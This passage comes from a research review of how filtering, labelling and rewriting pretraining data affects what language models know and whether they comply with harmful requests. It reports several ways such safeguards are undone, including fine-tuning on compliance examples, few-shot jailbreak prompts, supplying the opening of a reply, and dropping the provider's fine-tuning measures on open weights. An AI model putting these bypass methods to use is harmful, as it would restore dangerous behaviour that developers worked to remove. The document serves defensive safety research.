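In Rathi and Radford's early experiments, even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests when trained on FineWeb. Rathi and Radford switched to FineWeb-Edu, a quality-filtered subset of FineWeb, so that the models trained with medical text left in would learn enough medicine. If the forget domain had been a dangerous one, the quality filter would have made the dangerous knowledge harder to withhold. The *Deep Ignorance* models also trained on quality-filtered data, from DCLM, and the word list still flagged more than 8% of it.

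The effect depends on the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu filter gives higher scores to school-level material, so it may keep explanations of basic virology while dropping specialist research. But Longpre and colleagues' biomedical results suggest that rejecting many papers in a field doesn't necessarily reduce a model's knowledge of it.

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones. A quality filter keeps 10% of ordinary documents but 30% of the dangerous ones, because they are well written. This leaves 3,000 dangerous documents and triples their share of the corpus from 0.01% to 0.03%. A blocklist filter that catches 95% of dangerous documents would instead leave 500, or 0.0005% of the corpus. Using both filters would leave 150 if their errors were independent, but those 150 would make up 0.0015% of the smaller corpus. A developer who repeats the smaller corpus to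 train for just as long would train the model on dangerous text three times as often as with the blocklist alone, though from fewer distinct documents.

A safety-based allowlist would avoid this, and people have discussed the idea publicly, for example in the LessWrong post *is there a safe version of the common crawl*. The closest experiment is probably by Maini and colleagues, who trained a model only on pages with a harm score of 0. They measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not how much dangerous science it knew, so the experiment doesn't show whether an allowlist lets less of that knowledge through.

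An allowlist based on a classifier's danger scores would admit any dangerous document the classifier wrongly scored as safe, just as a blocklist would, unless it also rejected documents the classifier couldn't judge reliably. An allowlist of whole sources can also admit dangerous text, because a trusted journal or encyclopedia can contain a few dangerous pages among thousands of harmless ones.

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* is somewhat stricter by default, because it removes documents that the classifier would have judged harmless. But it still keeps a document in an unfamiliar language if it contains none of the listed terms. A true safety allowlist would reject that document until someone had checked it, so it would lose a lot of harmless text in languages that its checkers couldn't read.

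## Alignment training after filtering

Developers who filter pretraining data usually also train the base model to behave well. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered its data, then trained a second model from the same base for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. Filtering could help such training by leaving less bad behaviour to correct, or hinder it by leaving the model unable to recognise what it should refuse. Experiments have found both effects. The results also depend on whether the developer only deletes unwanted text or also labels it, rewrites it or adds examples of good behaviour.

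### Training filtered models to refuse

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge still has to respond to requests for it. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their models how adults usually get botulism, it gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A refusal would be better than a confident false answer, so they tested whether models trained without medical text could learn to refuse medical questions.

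The experiment used four chat models with 1.8 billion parameters each. One had trained on unfiltered text, one on document-filtered text, and two on token-filtered text. Of those two, one was trained with loss masking alone and the other with removal, which adds placeholders. Each model was then fine-tuned to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions, which represented the forget domain, and to respond normally to non-medical instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which represented the retain domain. A model that learned this rule would refuse new health questions and still follow new non-medical instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which responses were refusals.

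The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals on Alpaca. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford conclude that token filtering makes alignment easier, but only token removal did better than no filtering.

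The doubling implies that the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the health questions, even after training on similar ones. More refusal training might have closed the gap. The three random seeds varied only the refusal training, so the comparison uses just one pretrained model per method.

In another version, the models only had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence. Removal again did best, but the document-filtered model did only slightly worse and rarely refused Alpaca instructions. Its earlier failure may therefore have come more from how it learned to write refusals than from difficulty recognising health questions. Neither version included biology questions, which a model taught to refuse medical questions seems most likely to refuse by mistake.

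### Unfamiliar words as a signal

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. A model trained with removal has never received "catheter" in a medical context, so that use of the word is unfamiliar. This would also explain why loss masking helped less, since masking leaves medical words in the input.

Tests with probes fit this explanation. Filtered models were only slightly worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing medical tokens from other tokens, and the gap shrank as models grew. But token-filtered models with 61 million parameters were much worse at distinguishing neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A developer who filters out several dangerous subjects may therefore struggle to train the model to respond differently to each.

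The 4chan experiment gave the opposite result for toxicity. Models were easier to steer away from toxic writing after training on some of it. Rathi and Radford see no contradiction, because abuse consists mostly of ordinary words, which a filtered model has read many times in harmless contexts. For example, "Go back where you came from" contains no unfamiliar word that could act as a signal.

This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by applying the same token filter to both medicine and abuse. It also implies a weakness in the refusal result, since a request that describes a dangerous procedure in everyday language might contain too few unfamiliar words to trigger a refusal.

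### Knowledge and behaviour

*Deep Ignorance* offers a broader explanation for the conflicting results, which it presents as speculative. It distinguishes precise knowledge, such as facts about virology, from propensities, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove most of what a model needs to learn it. A propensity requires no precise information, so removing documents may not prevent it, and some exposure to bad behaviour may help a model learn to avoid it.

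Researchers tested two chat models of 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The models had similar general abilities. The researchers tried to make both models comply with 250 harmful requests they had held back for testing.

Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt includes examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

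The fine-tuning took 1,218 steps, whereas the biology filter had resisted up to 10,000. This fits the idea that a model can learn to comply from a few thousand examples but needs far more text to learn a science. However, the biology models were four times as large, had no instruction training and were tested differently. The compliance test also included only one filtered model. A better experiment would filter the same corpus for knowledge in one run and for behaviour in another, then attack both models the same way.

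Longpre et al. and Welbl et al. both found that base models wrote less toxic text when it was filtered from their training data. But the evidence suggests that deleting harmful text is a weak safeguard against someone who later tries to bring the behaviour back. Filtered-out knowledge is not always hard to restore either, as results from the protein models show.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

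Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared deletion with labelling on the same text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: less toxic writing, less personal information, and Python code that follows a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code.

Their most successful method was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th segment and *c<sub>i</sub>* its tag, training maximises

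log *p*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …).

The model learned from all the text and also learned which kind follows each tag. To generate text, the researchers prompted it with the "good" tag. For the filtered models, they instead deleted documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second for good behaviour on all three tasks. The researchers measured lost ability by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much more capable model, and by this measure filtering did worst on the privacy and coding tasks. In a direct test of programming, however, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

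Neither method added examples of good conduct, so this comparison isolates the effect of labelling from that of deletion. It has the usual circularity, since the same classifier tagged the training text and scored the output for toxicity. The models also remained open to attack. Every method's results got worse over ten rounds of searching for prompts that provoked bad output, with no sign of levelling off.

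Korbak and colleagues also tried adding tags only late in training. On the privacy task, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with tags throughout and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. The second model also saw half as many tags, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The researchers fine-tuned some of the models on standard language tasks to measure ability, but didn't use this to check whether toxic writing returned.

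### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Maini and colleagues measured how often their 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems. After safety post-training, all the models complied with few harmful requests, but compliance rose after the mathematics fine-tuning.

The rate rose more in the model pretrained only on the safest pages than in the one pretrained on raw web text, and adding rewritten pages brought it down to 33.6%. For the most harmful pages, the researchers then generated conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Adding these to the training data lowered the rate to 25.1%. They also turned such conversations into articles with a moral lesson, and adding those lowered it further to 20.0%.

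A developer who compared only the raw-text model and the last one would conclude that the whole package cut compliance by 18.8 percentage points. The steps show that deletion and addition had opposite effects:

| Pretraining text | Nothing added | Rewrites, refusals and moral lessons added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | No result |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 20.0% |

Deletion raised compliance by 5.0 points, and the additions then lowered it by 23.8. There is no result for the additions without deletion. They might work as well, or better, with the raw text left in, in which case deletion would contribute nothing to this kind of safety. Or the harmful pages might undermine the additions, and deletion would then help once good examples were present. The three additions are also hard to compare because they were applied in sequence, and the later ones might have done less on their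 own.

The researchers then inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful text, so that it made up 5% of each passage, and left it out of safe text. The model learned to predict the token near harmful content. When the trained model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

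Combining the additions with tags and SafeBeam lowered compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning to 8.4%. When the researchers used tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so learning them in pretraining seems to matter. The 8.4% can't be credited to training data alone, because SafeBeam changes how the model chooses its words.

### When to add the examples

Sam and colleagues used the same additions to test when to introduce them. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and, in some runs, tagged text at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never.

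With ordinary text generation, models that began receiving the additions 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, both as base models and after safety post-training. After fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, adding them from the start of training worked best at all three stages, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

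Starting later also means adding fewer examples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. With ordinary generation, an intermediate number of added examples gave the best results. This suggests that timing has some effect of its own, but an intermediate number could also be best regardless of timing. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of added examples and vary only when it saw them.

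Every model in this study began with filtered text, so the study measures the effect of the additions but not of filtering itself. The additions also supplied knowledge. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was 12.7% with additions from the start and 6.0% with safe text alone. Knowing less about the world may partly explain why the safe-only model handled harmful prompts badly.

### Dangerous facts that safe facts imply

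In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) question whether a perfect filter would be enough. They invented drugs and health effects, which let them control every fact a model saw. They treat a sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable because patients need to know about side effects. They treat the reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", as harmful because it answers someone looking for a way to hurt a person.

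The models had 135 million parameters and were trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then trained to refuse harmful questions. The next table shows how often two attacks still got a harmful answer. In the first, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a different, harmless task.

| Pretraining text | Supplied opening | After harmless fine-tuning |
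|---|---|---|
| Harmful direction deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| All mentions of harmful effects deleted | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Harmful direction rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful direction deleted, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Models that never saw examples going from a side effect back to its cause could still make that inference, because they had learned from safe examples how to go from effect to cause. Deleting all mentions of harmful effects prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

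This result complicates the distinction in *Deep Ignorance*. Deleting direct statements about which drug causes heart failure was not enough to remove that knowledge, even though it is the kind of precise fact that filtering should suit. Filtering works best for knowledge that a model can't infer from the remaining data. Real science is much messier than this artificial world, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real model would fill such gaps.

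Rewriting also did worse than deletion here, probably because a model can still learn which drug is dangerous from a warning about it. Rewriting helped in Maini and colleagues' experiments, but they measured whether models tried to comply, not whether they knew the facts needed to do so. Rewriting may therefore work better for changing behaviour than for limiting knowledge, which fits the distinction in *Deep Ignorance*.

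### Safety verdicts within the text

Li and colleagues call the safety verdicts in the last row "reflections." They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. They insert this verdict after the passage. After an unsafe verdict, they also add a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop once it has written something harmful. Post-training uses the same format.

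They tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They deleted no data for this purpose, so comparing the model with an otherwise similar one measures the effect of adding verdicts in pretraining and post-training. The model with verdicts complied with almost no harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ordinary model and Maini and colleagues' finished model each complied with more than 75%.

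Li and colleagues trained another model with verdicts only in post-training to find out what pretraining contributed. It also held up well after harmless fine-tuning, so that part of the gain didn't require changing pretraining. After hostile fine-tuning, however, a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training quickly stopped giving them. Adding verdicts in pretraining also raised the share of unsafe responses the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, but lowered precision from 97.8% to 94.9%. Among models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the larger ones learned to recognise unsafe text much better from post-training alone, so verdicts in pretraining may matter less as models grow.

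These results depend on a company controlling the model. Li and colleagues assumed that customers could fine-tune it only through the company's service. The company mixed around 30 of its own training examples into each customer's data and changed the format of every conversation so that the model began with a verdict. Without these two measures, compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after hostile fine-tuning. People who download a model's weights can omit both measures, so the method offers little protection against deliberate misuse of open-weight models.
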